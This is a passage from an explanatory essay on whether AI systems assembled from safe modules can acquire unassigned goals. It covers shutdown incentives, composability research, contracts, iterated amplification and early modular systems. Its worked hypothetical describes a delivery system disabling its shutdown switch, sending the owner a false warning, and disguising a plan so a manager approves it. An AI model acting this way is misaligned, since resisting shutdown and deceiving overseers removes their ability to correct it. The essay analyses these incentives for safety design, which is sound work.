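If the predictor doesn't represent the switch, its forecast for A is too optimistic, and the error happens to keep the switch intact. Either the lower risk or the penalty was enough to protect the switch when there were ten parcels. In the last row, where there are a hundred, even the two together fail, because a shutdown after five would leave 95 undelivered. A fixed penalty therefore has to be large relative to the whole job, or the job has to be kept small, as Drexler recommends.

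A penalty also has to cover every form of interference. Under another possible plan, C, the system sends the owner a false warning that a shutdown would damage the van. If writing the message reduces deliveries by 0.3 of a parcel and the owner always believes it, C scores 9.7. A scorer that subtracts points only for tampering with the switch would leave that score unchanged, and the loop would choose C over A and B.

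The example depends on five conditions:

1. The score depends on what happens after the possible shutdown.
2. The predictor represents the shutdown and the effect of the system's actions on it.
3. The generator can produce a plan that interferes.
4. The tool-runner can carry out that plan, and the loop passes it on without anyone's approval.
5. The expected gain is larger than the cost and any penalty.

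If any one of these conditions fails, the system leaves the switch alone. A builder can therefore prevent the problem in several ways without solving machine motivation as a whole. But the second and third conditions become easier to meet as the predictor and the generator improve, and a customer who wants better deliveries will ask for those improvements.

Disabling the switch is an instrumental goal that serves an assigned one. It also counts as new, since no module has it and it helps us predict what the van will do. It is nothing like an organising drive, because once the system has delivered the tenth parcel, L is zero and disabling the switch would lose the equivalent of half a parcel for no gain. But an assistant with a standing order to keep the shelves full never finishes its task, so its incentive to disable a switch would not end in this way.

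### How a short-sighted actor learns to look ahead

The loop compares whole plans before it acts, but a system can also learn to pursue distant rewards without a part that handles sequences of steps. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) give the example of actor-critic methods, a family of reinforcement learning algorithms. They describe a myopic actor and a passive critic that together become capable of long-term planning.

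The actor picks whichever action currently has the highest rating, using no other information. The critic supplies the ratings, which are estimates of the total reward that will follow each action, but never acts itself. After every step, the algorithm corrects the rating of the action just taken. In the simplest version, the new rating is the reward received plus the rating of the next action.

Suppose a robot forklift stands at the entrance to a storeroom. It can pick up a nearby box, which earns a reward of 1 and ends the trip. Or it can open a door and drive down an aisle, which earn nothing, and then unload at a shelf for a reward of 10. All actions start with a rating of zero, and the actor sometimes tries things at random. The first time it goes through the door and unloads, only unloading gets a higher rating, because the earlier steps earned nothing and led to actions still rated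 zero. On the second such trip, driving down the aisle gets a rating of 10, because unloading, the next action, is now rated 10. On the third, opening the door gets 10 too. From then on, the actor opens the door instead of picking up the box, although it only compares their ratings of 10 and 1.

Planning here means behaviour directed at a distant reward, since the system never writes down a list of steps. This makes it less flexible than the loop with a predictor, which could disable a switch the first time it had reason to. The forklift would normally have to find the trick by chance in training, or find something that its neural networks treat as similar. If shutdowns interrupted its training trips and some action happened to prevent the shutdowns, that action's ratings would rise in the same way as the door's rating.

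Hammond and colleagues classify this example as an emergent capability and treat emergent goals separately. To identify goals, they apply Dennett's test, whether attributing a goal helps predict behaviour, to whole groups. It would be unreasonable to say that a single termite has the goal of building a mound, but attributing that goal to the colony predicts what the colony will do. They suggest that a group of AI agents that come to rely on one another might likewise have self-preservation as an instrumental goal, even if no single agent does. In early 2025, they considered the idea quite speculative and knew of no example among advanced AI agents, though there were simpler cases, such as a swarm of small robots, modelled on termites, that built large structures without central coordination.

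### When two parts count as one agent

Does the actor-critic pair have a goal that neither part has? Kenton and colleagues analyse a version in which the actor acts only once. The actor chooses an action A, which changes the state of the world, and the state determines the reward R. The critic provides a list Q with a rating for each action, so the chosen action has the rating Y = Q(A). In the model, the two parts maximise different quantities:

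Actor's utility = Y

Critic's utility = −(R − Y)²

The actor does best by following the critic's ratings, and the critic does best by rating accurately, so neither part's objective is the reward itself. A standard method for inferring incentives from a diagram would therefore suggest that neither part has an incentive to influence the state of the world. Yet together they influence it in whatever way brings more reward.

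Kenton and colleagues proposed that one could redraw the pair as a single agent that maximises R, and Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) proved in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* that this simpler model is valid. They used a strict standard of validity. When a change is made to the detailed model and its consequences are worked out and summarised, the result must match that of the corresponding change in the simple model. This must hold for every change that the comparison covers.

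In a system that chooses between two delivery routes, a critic rates each route and an actor takes the one rated higher. If the northern route earns 3 and the southern one 5, an accurate critic rates them 3 and 5, and the actor goes south. If a flood then reduces the southern route's reward to 2, the critic lowers its rating to 2 and the actor goes north. A single agent that maximised reward would make the same choices. However, this depends on the critic continuing to learn. If an engineer freezes its ratings before the flood, the actor keeps driving south for a reward of 2, and the pair no longer behaves as if it were maximising reward. For the same reason, Kenton and colleagues classify a reinforcement-learning system together with its training process as an agent, but generally not the trained policy alone once it has stopped adapting.

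Jørgensen and colleagues also prove a result that favours the modular view. They give two conditions under which a whole is not an agent, except in the trivial sense that anything is an agent with a constant utility function. The first is that every part that makes up the decision follows a rule that stays fixed however the rest of the world works. The second is that the simple model distinguishes all the inputs on which the decision can depend. A system of fixed modules with fixed connections could meet both conditions.

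The theorem offers less protection than it seems to. It rules out only agency defined as a policy that adapts to changes in how the world works. A delivery system whose modules never change could meet the theorem's conditions and still choose plan B, because its predictor already represents the switch and so the calculation doesn't require the system to adapt. Few customers would want a warehouse predictor that never learns, and if the company retrains it every night, the system no longer meets the first condition.

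The rule for combining the parts' choices can matter as much as the parts themselves. Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in all, each with preferences about pollution. They altered those preferences, as a tax might, and tested whether treating each country as one agent predicted its new pollution level better than a baseline that assumed no change. When the median vote decided, the one-agent model had 89% less error than the baseline. It had 95% less under a scheme that charges voters for the effect of their votes on everyone else. When a randomly chosen citizen decided for the country, the model did 9% worse than the baseline. The simulation used simple preferences, but it suggests that whether many utility maximisers behave like one depends partly on the procedure for combining their choices.

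### Which connections matter?

An agent needs a goal, information about its situation, an ability to plan and some means of acting. These can come from different places. When a driver uses a route-finder, the driver supplies the goal and the means of acting, and the software supplies the plan. Together they form an agent with the driver's goal. If the software also steers, the driver supplies only the destination. If the software also chooses destinations by following a standing order, it has all four things an agent needs.

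In *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019) drew Drexler's services as a causal influence diagram, which makes such connections visible. This kind of diagram shows decisions, utilities and other variables, with arrows for causal influence and for the information available to each decision. Each service has its own decision and utility, and the output of one can be the input of another. For example, one might provide a model of the world, another plans, and a third decisions. The diagram has no utility for the collection as a whole. Everitt and colleagues accept that the services can be very competent together, but comment that the overall system "does not naturally fit" the view of AI as an agent.

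That accurately describes what the builders specified, but it isn't enough to predict how the collection will behave. The actor-critic diagram has no shared utility either, yet its two parts act as one agent. To find out whether a set of services also acts as one agent, someone has to change how the world responds to its actions and see whether the whole system adjusts.

Some of the most important arrows run through the outside world. Everitt and colleagues describe a system that predicts share prices and is rewarded for being right. If traders trust it, a prediction that a company's shares will soon be worthless may bankrupt the company, which makes the prediction correct. In the warehouse, the predictor might forecast that a product won't sell. The assistant then stops stocking it, nobody buys it, and the forecast counts as a success in the nightly retraining. Nobody built the predictor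 to influence sales, and it couldn't while it was a separate product. Connecting it to the assistant lets its forecasts affect the data that developers use to judge them. A predictor trained only on records that its own answers couldn't influence has no incentive to make its forecasts come true, and would go on forecasting as if its answers had no effect. Everitt and colleagues also discuss a remedy called a counterfactual oracle, which is rewarded for correctly predicting what would happen if nobody read its answer.

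Training can create connections that don't appear in a diagram of the finished system. Kenton and colleagues examine a proposal to stop content recommenders from nudging people towards extreme views, which make their clicks easier to predict. The recommender would be scored on the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, not on actual clicks. An earlier analysis had concluded that the recommender would then have no incentive to change anyone's opinions. Kenton and colleagues show that this depends on how the user model was made. If developers trained it on records of how people reacted to recommendations, then the ways recommendations change people have shaped the model, and through it the recommender's choices. An engineer who saw only the modules and their interfaces could not tell this case from the safe one.

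### Can a search return an agent?

In the parcel example, somebody deliberately wrote a loop that acts. Bostrom argues that agent-like behaviour could also come from software that its makers meant only as a tool. In ordinary software, the programmer works out a method and the computer follows it. For harder problems, the programmer may only be able to specify what counts as a solution and must leave the computer to search for one. Bostrom thinks such a search can go wrong in two ways once it is powerful and general enough.

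A search may return a solution that meets the stated criterion but that nobody would have wanted. Even weak searches do this. In one experiment he describes, an evolutionary algorithm had to design an oscillator without a capacitor, a component engineers normally consider indispensable. Its design used the tracks on the circuit board as an aerial to pick up and amplify signals from nearby computers. A search over plans for running a company could return something equally unexpected, and a person who followed the plan could cause harm even if the software never acted.

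The software might instead manage its own search, first planning which options to examine and how to use the computer's time. If this planning is capable enough, it could produce a strategy that begins with getting more computers and removing anyone likely to interrupt, and software that carried out this strategy would no longer be just a tool.

The second possibility arises only if the software can remove an interrupter before it has finished its answer, however powerful its search is. An ordinary route-finder also decides which roads to examine first, but while searching it can only examine more roads. A planner that is allowed to run code, rent servers or send messages while it prepares a plan has operations that could remove an interrupter, but one that can only rearrange numbers in a fixed amount of memory does not. Bostrom's objection to tools leads him to conclude that it may be safer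 to build an agent on purpose, with a modular design that separates its values from its beliefs so that people can inspect them.

AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong makes a bolder argument in a post called *Tools want to become agents*. Suppose people ask a highly capable tool for the best plan to achieve some goal with the resources they have. One of those resources is the tool itself, which may be far better at the work than anything else they own. So for almost any goal, the best plan would be to turn the tool into an agent with that goal. This needn't be an explicit step in the plan. It could happen as a side effect, or the plan could lead people to consult the tool constantly and always follow its advice.

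Readers objected in the comments that a tool does nothing by default. One argued that a tool told to do a finite task and stop would not create an agent to continue it, because that would disobey the order to stop. Armstrong answered that a tool can suggest a plan and stop, and the plan may still turn the tool into an agent. He conceded that his argument clearly holds only in a toy setup, and that working out how far it generalises is a much longer project.

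The objection is right that proposing a plan is not acting on it. The word "want" in the post's title is too strong, since a tool can give a plan the highest score without doing anything to get people to adopt it. But this defence depends on what the scorer evaluates. Suppose the planner has no tool-runner, only shows its plans to a manager, and scores each plan by what would happen if someone carried it out. It will then display "disable the switch, then deliver" with a score of 9.5, and the manager can refuse.

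Now suppose a second planner scores each message by what would happen if the manager read it. If the manager accepts an honest version of plan B 10% of the time and otherwise chooses A, the honest message scores 0.1 × 9.5 + 0.9 × 9 = 9.05. If the manager accepts a message that disguises plan B as routine electrical maintenance 90% of the time, that message scores 9.45, so the second planner will choose it. Both planners only make suggestions, and their code might differ by a single line.

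Even a tool that accurately describes its plans may offer people only bad ones. In an earlier post, *Tools versus agents*, Armstrong imagines a superintelligent tool that lists one plan to kill everyone and another to cure all diseases. An agent would carry out the first, but people reading the list could pick the second. He thinks a real list would more likely contain pages of variations on killing or lobotomising humanity, and the good plans might not appear. The list would still be valuable because it would show that the goal was flawed before anyone acted on it. If the plans were more complicated, however, people would have to rely on the tool's own summaries of them.

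A plan can also do harm without any agency. In a short exchange under *Tools want to become agents*, one reader imagined a machine with two modules, one for each of two types of problem. The owner asks it to solve a problem of the first type as cheaply as possible, so it sells the second module on eBay and counts the money towards the cost. The next day the owner has a problem of the second type, which the machine can no longer solve. Another reader asked how anyone would stop people from making a tool more like an agent when each small step seems like a good idea at the time. For example, a manager who has accepted several hundred sensible delivery plans in a row has good reason to let the software send the next one straight to the van.

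## If every part is safe, is the whole safe?

An engineer who inspected the parcel system one module at a time would have approved every module. How much the engineer could conclude about the whole system depends on the property being checked. If no part of a machine contains lead, the machine contains no lead, but a machine may be too big for a door even though each of its parts fits through. Engineers call a property composable if every system built from parts that have it, following stated assembly rules, has it too.

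Computer security researchers studied this problem long before people worried about AI agents. They wanted to verify small systems and then connect them into larger ones, so they needed to know whether the larger systems would still protect secret information.

### Secrets that leak only after connection

Imagine a computer with secret users and public users. It takes inputs from both groups, but public users see only its public outputs. The computer scientists Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer proposed a test called noninterference. Take any sequence of inputs, delete the secret ones, and run the machine again. The machine passes if this never changes what the public sees:

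public output(all inputs) = public output(inputs without the secret ones)

The test makes sense only if the inputs completely determine the outputs. For systems that also depend on timing or chance, researchers used a more general version called deducibility security. A system meets it if public users can never rule out any sequence of secret inputs from what they observe.

In the late 1980s, the security researcher Daryl McCullough found that two systems that each meet this requirement can fail it once connected. His papers on the subject include *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (1988). *Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment* (Brackin, Foley and colleagues, 1996), a report McCullough co-wrote, gives the following example.

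System A sends and receives secret messages and counts them all. At an unpredictable moment it sends a public "stop" signal, then publicly announces whether its count is odd or even. The announcement reveals nothing about how many secret messages A received, because A may have sent any number of its own before the signal. System B works the same way, except that it receives the stop signal instead of sending it.

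When the two systems are connected, A's secret messages and stop signal go to B, and B's secret messages go to A. Every secret message between them adds one to both counts. If A sends two and B sends one, both counts are 3 and both systems announce "odd". But if somebody outside also sends A a secret message, A's count is 4, and it announces "even" while B announces "odd". Anyone who sees that the announcements differ knows that at least one secret message came from outside. This is a small leak, but Brackin and colleagues warn that connecting several slightly leaky systems can produce a very leaky one.

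The trouble comes from B. It can normally mask a secret input by sending a secret message afterwards, but if the stop signal arrives immediately after the input, B has no time to do so. McCullough proposed a stronger property, restrictiveness, that excludes such cases. Call two states of a system alike if they differ only in secret information. A system is restrictive if it meets three conditions:

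1. It can accept any input in any state.
2. If two states are alike, inputs that look the same to the public leave them alike.
3. If two states are alike, then for anything the system can output from one, it can output something from the other that looks the same to the public, and the resulting states are again alike.

McCullough (1990), in *A hookup theorem for multilevel security*, presents restrictiveness as a property that systems keep when they are connected. The proof takes a connected pair, A and B, and compares two runs whose starting states are alike. If A sends a message in one run, condition 3 ensures that it can send one that looks the same in the other. Condition 2 ensures that B's states are still alike after B receives the message. The same reasoning applies to B's messages to A, so no exchange between them can make a secret difference public.

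Safety can therefore be composable, but each part may need a stronger property than the one people want from the whole. Requiring the stronger property can rule out harmless parts, such as system B, which fails restrictiveness but would be harmless on its own. Feedback between the parts also matters. In *The composability of non-interference* (1995), Zakinthinos and Lee proved McCullough's conjecture that noninterference survives connection when there is no feedback, and gave a method of connecting systems that preserves it when there is. The warehouse assistant has a lot of feedback, because the results of its actions go back into its memory and influence its next plan.

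You can't establish from a single run that a system keeps information secret, because that depends on what else could have happened. Whether a system is an agent also depends on what it would do in other circumstances, and the parcel-delivery loop has already shown that a system can have goals even if none of its parts do.

### Call forwarding and call blocking

Telephone companies had a similar problem with ordinary services. From the 1960s, computer-controlled exchanges let them sell features such as call forwarding and voice mail. Engineers usually specify each feature without knowledge of the others, to keep the design modular (Nakamura, Leelaprute and colleagues, 2004). Zave's *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction* (1999), written at AT&T, defines feature interaction as any way in which features modify or influence one another. It lists many cases where each feature does its job but the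 customer still gets the wrong result.

In one case, Carol blocks all calls from Alice. Bob forwards his calls to Carol, and the forwarding feature replaces the caller's number with Bob's because Bob is responsible for that part of the call. When Alice rings Bob, the call gets through to Carol because it appears to come from Bob. In another case, Bob emails Alice from an anonymous address. He goes on holiday and sets up an automatic reply, which answers Alice's next message from his real address and reveals who he is.

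In *A feature-interaction benchmark for IN and beyond*, Cameron, Griffeth and colleagues (1993) called such interactions a major roadblock to introducing new features quickly in a market with many suppliers. The number of combinations is part of the difficulty. Twenty optional features make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and each feature may have several settings.

Engineers can't forbid all interactions between features, because some are useful. Zave describes a doctor who has a personal number used only for medical work, and who calls patients from home with that number as the caller ID. If a patient rings back, the call goes through the doctor's call-finding feature and reaches the right place. Often the same interaction is good for one customer and bad for another. Suppose Alice forwards her calls to Bob, and Bob forwards his to Carol. If Alice is on holiday and Bob is her secretary,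 her calls should follow him to Carol's phone. But if Bob is on holiday and Alice is borrowing his office, her calls should stop at Bob's phone, because Carol is Bob's secretary.

The warehouse assistant could easily have such a fault. If the owner blocks a supplier, a purchasing module might correctly stop ordering from it, while another module replaces the unavailable products with equivalent ones from a reseller that buys them from the blocked supplier. This is evidence that useful parts don't always make a harmless whole, but it isn't evidence either way about whether the whole has goals. Such faults can occur without goals, as when the telephone network connected Alice to Carol though nothing in it was trying to.

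### Promises with conditions

Since the 1980s, computer scientists have developed a more constructive approach called assume-guarantee reasoning. Each part has a contract made up of an assumption about its surroundings and a guarantee of what the part will do if that assumption holds. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that issues refunds. The assumption is that a policy service provides valid authorisation information, and the guarantee is that the agent issues refunds only within the authorised limit.

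Contracts become useful when one part's guarantee satisfies another part's assumption. Suppose the warehouse's price module guarantees that its list is correct to within 10%, assuming that suppliers updated their prices today. The planner guarantees that the true cost of an order exceeds £1,000 by no more than the error in the list, assuming that the error is at most 10%. If the suppliers have updated their prices, the owner can conclude that no order will cost more than £1,100, without knowing how either module works. In general, if the surroundings satisfy assumption A₁, and guarantee G₁ implies assumption A₂, then the connected pair guarantees both G₁ and G₂.

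Circular guarantees require more care. If the planner is guaranteed to behave only as long as the predictor does, and the predictor only as long as the planner does, both could misbehave from the start without violating either guarantee. Engineers avoid this by requiring each part to meet its guarantee until after the other has violated its own, so neither can be the first to misbehave.

The method works only if the contracts cover every way one part can affect another. In the warehouse, parts can affect each other through a shared memory or through a forecast that changes what customers buy. The builders must also know the environment well enough to say whether the contracts' assumptions hold there. Finally, someone has to specify the right guarantee, because the limit of £1,100 per order doesn't prevent the planner from placing fifty orders a day.

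Ordinary program code often meets these requirements well enough. *Agentic Model Checking* (2026) describes a system in which AI agents propose contracts for a program's functions and a conventional checker verifies them within set bounds. The system found confirmed defects in heavily tested code, including device drivers. The agents do the work that takes judgement, but the results don't depend on trusting them because the checker is deterministic.

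### When a part is a language model

A programmer can read a sorting function and prove that it returns a sorted list, but nobody can prove from a language model's parameters that it will order a list validly or as instructed. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026) examines 496 places where 40 popular open-source agent systems call a language model. It points out that such a call is guaranteed to give the promised result only where the surrounding program checks it. In the systems studied, 48% of the models' outputs influenced which code ran next or were themselves executed. 71% of the outputs were used only by the program or other models, so an unchecked mistake could easily pass from part to part without a person seeing it.

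Developers can work with probabilities instead of certainty. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, propose this for agents such as a care-home robot that must visit three rooms and bring water if a resident needs it. One layer checks the robot's plan against its instructions and the home's rules before it sets off. A second checks whether conditions allow the plan, and might find that a room is closed for a clinical procedure. The third controls the robot's movements and stops it if somebody steps into the corridor. Bensalem and colleagues argue that no single check could do all three jobs, because the information each job needs becomes available at a different time.

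If the layers keep their guarantees with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, then

P(all three hold) ≥ p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2

If three layers each work 99% of the time, the system is safe at least 97% of the time. By the same reasoning, a system of twenty such parts is safe at least 80% of the time, but a system of a hundred has no guaranteed minimum. The real figure may be much better. All hundred parts would work about 37% of the time if their failures were independent, and 99% of the time if they always failed together.

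Shared failures are a problem when one part is supposed to catch another's mistakes. If a planner and a checker each fail on 1% of tasks independently, a mistake gets through on 0.01% of tasks. If they are copies of the same model and fail on the same tasks, a mistake gets through on 1%, a hundred times as often. Bensalem and colleagues suggest using different models in different layers, but note that the models would still share much of their training data.

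The probabilities are also hard to measure. Each step of an agent's work depends on what it has already done, so a thousand steps don't provide a thousand independent tests. After a model update, developers have to measure everything again. A contract normally guarantees nothing once its assumption fails. Bensalem and colleagues would prefer guarantees that weaken gradually, but this requires a measure of how far a plan has strayed from the acceptable ones. Such measures exist for speed and time but not for the meaning of a plan, since adding the word "not" reverses the meaning while barely changing the text.

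Another solution is to require no promise from the language model. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, an October 2026 paper on commitments that AI agents cannot break, an agent must attach to every tool call a mathematical proof that the call respects a contract. A checker runs the call only if the proof is correct. The guarantee holds for every agent, including a deceptive one, because it doesn't rely on any assumptions about the agent. It does rely on accurate models of the tools and on a contract that covers everything that matters. A spending limit is easy to write down, but it is much harder to write a rule against misleading the owner, as the false warning did in the parcel example.

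### Two harmless permissions

Even a complete set of correct parts can together have an ability that no part has. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves this with a model of three abilities, u₁, u₂ and f, in which a system can achieve f if and only if it has both u₁ and u₂. If f is forbidden, a part with only u₁ or only u₂ is safe, but a system that combines the two parts is not. In the warehouse, u₁ could be reading customers' addresses, u₂ sending email to outsiders, and f passing the addresses to a stranger.

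Spera acknowledges that the mathematics isn't new, and that security researchers have long known that attackers can combine permissions. He contributes methods for finding such combinations and holds a provisional patent on them. Given a list of which abilities combine to produce which others, a computer can quickly work out everything that a collection of parts can achieve. Of the recorded tasks from two public benchmarks, 42.6% involved a step that required several abilities at once. That figure doesn't measure how often combinations do harm, because a step that requires several abilities can be harmless. In an example Spera made up to illustrate the method, a travel assistant needs both flight and hotel details to work out the best price.

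A stricter check on the components can work, so he goes too far in concluding that checking components can never be enough, however carefully people design them. In this example, if the company refused to install any part that can email outsiders, no combination of the remaining parts could reach f. The company would lose a useful feature, much as restrictiveness excludes system B. A more serious difficulty is that somebody has to list the combinations beforehand, and a language model may find one that isn't on the list.

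Being able to achieve f is also different from aiming to achieve it. Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, argue that a system can have much more agency than its parts. But by agency they mean autonomy in choosing the means to a specified goal, which they distinguish from the stronger condition of generating one's own goals. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) likewise rejects the assumption that safe components make safe systems, because the joint answers of groups of models changed with the order in which the models contributed. Studies have also found that combined models can do harmful tasks that each alone would not or could not do, but a person supplied the goal in those studies, so they are evidence only about capability.

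### A strong system made of well-behaved assistants

Iterated amplification, a prominent proposal for AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend), depends on parts that behave well separately still behaving well when combined. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposes it for tasks too complicated for a person to judge directly, where training on an easier substitute could teach an AI the wrong thing.

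The process starts with a person, H, and a simple assistant, A₀. In the amplification step, H divides a hard problem into easier ones, gives them to many copies of A₀, and combines the answers. In the distillation step, developers train a new assistant, A₁, to imitate what this whole team does, but faster. H then works with copies of A₁ on harder problems. *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, a critical post about the proposal, summarises the loop as

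Aₙ₊₁ = Distil(Amplify(H, Aₙ))

If H wants to know whether to open a second warehouse, one copy might estimate demand, another compare rents, and a third check the first two answers for errors. Each new assistant is meant to be more capable than the last and just as well behaved. Christiano and colleagues showed that the method can learn complex behaviours in algorithmic environments, but Christiano and Amodei described this work as preliminary and had not yet used feedback from people.

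Eliezer Yudkowsky objected in 2018 that a whole does not generally inherit the good behaviour of its parts. He adapted the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment about a man who answers questions in Chinese by following written rules, without understanding a word. Searle used it to argue that running a program isn't enough for understanding, while Yudkowsky used it to argue that a whole system may understand something that the person inside does not. If the rules have the man write restaurant orders in Chinese, he won't know that he is ordering food, so his kindness and excellent taste in food won't influence the orders. Similarly, thousands of decent people could carry out the steps of a harmful program without any of them being able to tell that it was harmful.

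Yudkowsky proposed a test in which each assistant works for one day, starts out knowing only arithmetic, and can learn algebra by the evening. He asked whether a large number of them could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks that requires calculus. He suspected that they could do so only by blindly operating a larger program that understood calculus. Their good intentions would then not constrain that program, because they could not tell what it was using the method for.

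Distillation also worried him. A perfect imitation of a good person would be as good as the original, but he thought making one would require an AI already dangerously capable. An imperfect imitation might pass every test and still do something extra. It is easy to check that a program solves a Rubik's cube, but much harder to check that it does nothing else, such as secretly using the computer's memory chips to send radio signals.

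Christiano agreed that well-behaved parts are not enough. He argued that misalignment results from particular kinds of optimisation, meaning search for whatever scores best. He hoped to start with weak assistants that do no harmful optimisation, combine them in a way that adds none, and repeat. He didn't rely on perfect imitation. A more capable overseer would examine how a new assistant reached its answers, and other techniques would look for situations in which it might behave badly. An imperfect copy could then be less competent without being malicious. He called these hard problems and said he would largely give up on the approach if either kind of check proved impossible.

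They also disagreed about how far people can divide intellectual work into small pieces. Christiano thought experiments on simple tasks could settle this. Language models have since become very good at imitating human writing, which makes Yudkowsky's doubts about imitation look weaker than they did in 2018. But a model that convincingly imitates a decent person's writing may not remain decent when a million copies of it each work on a fragment of a problem.

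Like McCullough's solution, Christiano's reply requires a stronger property in the parts and a safe way of connecting them. McCullough could define his property exactly and prove that connecting the parts preserves it, but nobody has an equally exact definition of harmful optimisation. The parcel example also suggests that examining the assistants would not be enough, because the optimisation there came from the rule that picked the best plan. H could introduce optimisation in the same way, for instance by always choosing the assistants' most persuasive answer.

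### Testing an unfinished system

A cautious builder might add one part at a time and stop at the first sign of trouble. This works well if new abilities appear gradually. They may not, according to a theory by Ben Goertzel, who designed the OpenCog system for building general AI from cooperating processes. *Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy* (Goertzel, 2017) defines cognitive synergy as a relationship in which processes help each other when they get stuck. For example, a reasoning process with too many possibilities to examine might pass the problem to a process that searches memories of similar cases, then continue from the result. This counts as synergy if the detour takes fewer resources than continuing alone.

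Goertzel and Wigmore (2011), in *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?*, imagine a general AI that needs ten components. With eight it would be severely impaired, and with six or seven it might do almost nothing. They also hypothesize a "tricky cognitive synergy", in which a simple program built for any particular task would beat the unfinished system at that task. If so, poor test results would be little help in judging how close the system was to general intelligence.

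They wanted to explain why researchers like themselves had so few impressive demonstrations, and they said they had proved nothing. The hypothesis could also be used to excuse a design that would never work. But if it is even partly right, it is a problem for a builder who relies on tests of the unfinished system. In Spera's terms, an ability that requires ten others at once is absent from a system that has nine of them. A warehouse assistant could pass every safety test for months because it lacked an ability it needed to do harm, and then gain that ability in a routine upgrade.

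## What did modular AI systems do before large language models?

The warehouse assistant is imaginary, but researchers have been assembling AI systems from separate parts since the 1970s. Six of these systems, all built without large language models, give some idea of how often joining parts produced a new ability and how often it produced a goal nobody had assigned. Their builders described them in detail, but mostly to report how well they worked, and hardly anyone was looking for unwanted goals.

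### Weak parts, strong wholes

Hearsay-II, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, took spoken questions about a collection of computer science abstracts. Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, in *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*, call its modules knowledge sources. One divided the sound into segments and another proposed syllables. Others proposed words, checked the grammar or predicted which word might come next. The knowledge sources worked through a shared database, the blackboard, instead of calling each other directly. Each became active when a certain kind of entry appeared on the blackboard, and it responded by adding or changing entries. When a syllable appeared, for example, the word module added words that contained it. Many actions were usually waiting at once, so a scheduler estimated how much each would help to recognise the sentence and ran the most promising first.

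Some of the parts performed poorly. The word module proposed only about 75% of the words the speaker had said, and it gave a correct word an average rank of about 4.5 against some 20 wrong ones. The whole program still interpreted 91% of its test sentences correctly with a vocabulary of 1,011 words, although the test had only 23 sentences, all from one speaker. Performance depended heavily on how the parts worked together. In one experiment, the program made errors in 48% of sentences when it ran every applicable knowledge source in no particular order. Using the scheduler reduced this to 29% and more than halved the computing time. The choice of parts mattered even more. The first complete version, in January 1976, got over 90% of sentences wrong with a vocabulary of only 250 words. By the end of the year, a version with the same blackboard design but substantially different knowledge sources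 got 19% wrong, counting every sentence that was not correct word for word.

Harpy, a rival program from the same university, combined all its knowledge of sounds, words and grammar in one network of 15,000 nodes instead of separate modules. On the same test, it misinterpreted 5% of sentences, compared with 9% for Hearsay-II, and needed about a third of the computation. Erman and colleagues, who built Hearsay-II, attributed the difference partly to their program's weaker knowledge sources and lack of comparable tuning. They expected a single network to handle more complicated kinds of knowledge poorly.

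Hearsay-II's assigned goal was to find the most credible interpretation of a sentence. Like the loop in the parcel example, its scheduler chose the action with the highest estimated value. But it estimated that value from the changes an action would make to the blackboard, so it could not count a shutdown as a loss. One of the knowledge sources, STOP, ended the run once the program had found a good enough sentence or used up its resources.

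AlphaGo, the Go program that DeepMind introduced in 2016, shows the same gain in ability with much stronger parts. Its policy network suggested promising moves, its value network estimated the chance of winning from a given position, and a third component played quick simulated games, called rollouts, to the end. A tree search combined them by exploring the lines of play that the policy network rated highly and scoring the position at the end of each line as the average of the value network's estimate and the result of a rollout.

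In a *Nature* paper, DeepMind compared versions of AlphaGo with different parts missing. It rated them on the Elo scale, on which a 230-point lead means winning about 79% of games.

| Version of AlphaGo | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| All parts | 2890 |
| No value network | 2416 |
| No rollouts | 2177 |
| A simpler move suggester instead of the policy network | 2077 |
| The policy network alone, without search | 1517 |

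AlphaGo's policy network alone was almost 1,400 Elo points weaker than the complete program. Adding the other components made the program stronger without giving it any goal it hadn't been assigned. AlphaGo chose moves to win the current game, and its search, like an ordinary chess program's, covered only board positions.

### A program that sets its own subgoals

Soar is a more interesting case because it constantly creates goals. Laird, Newell and Rosenbloom (1987) present it in *SOAR* as an architecture for general intelligence, meaning a fixed set of mechanisms that can work on any task once somebody supplies the relevant knowledge. They had tried it on puzzles, tic-tac-toe, and about a quarter of the work of R1, an industrial program that configured computers.

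Soar treats every task as a search for a desired state. In the eight puzzle, that state is a target arrangement of eight numbered tiles on a three-by-three board, reached by sliding tiles into the one empty space. If-then rules propose moves and preferences between them, and a fixed procedure uses the preferences to choose a move. If the preferences don't determine a choice, Soar has reached an impasse, and the architecture automatically creates a subgoal to resolve it. When three moves are tied, for example, Soar may try each one in its working memory and compare the results. If it can't evaluate a result, it reaches another impasse and creates a subgoal within the first.

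Laird's (2022) *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* explains that Soar can plan without a planning module because planning comes from the way it deals with impasses. Well-known search methods appeared in much the same way. When Laird and colleagues added a rule for evaluating states and another for preferring moves that lead to better ones, Soar began hill climbing (repeatedly taking the step that looks best), though nobody had written a procedure for it. Soar also turns the result of each subgoal into a new rule, so it doesn't have to solve the same problem twice.

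Later versions of Soar have more modules, including a memory for facts, a memory for experiences, and a visual system. Together, they can answer questions that none of them could answer alone. In an example from Laird, a person asks an agent to imagine the word "WOW", turn it upside down, and say when it last saw the sister of the person the new word refers to. The visual system rotates the image and identifies the word "MOM". The memory for facts identifies the mother's sister, and the memory for experiences retrieves the last meeting with her.

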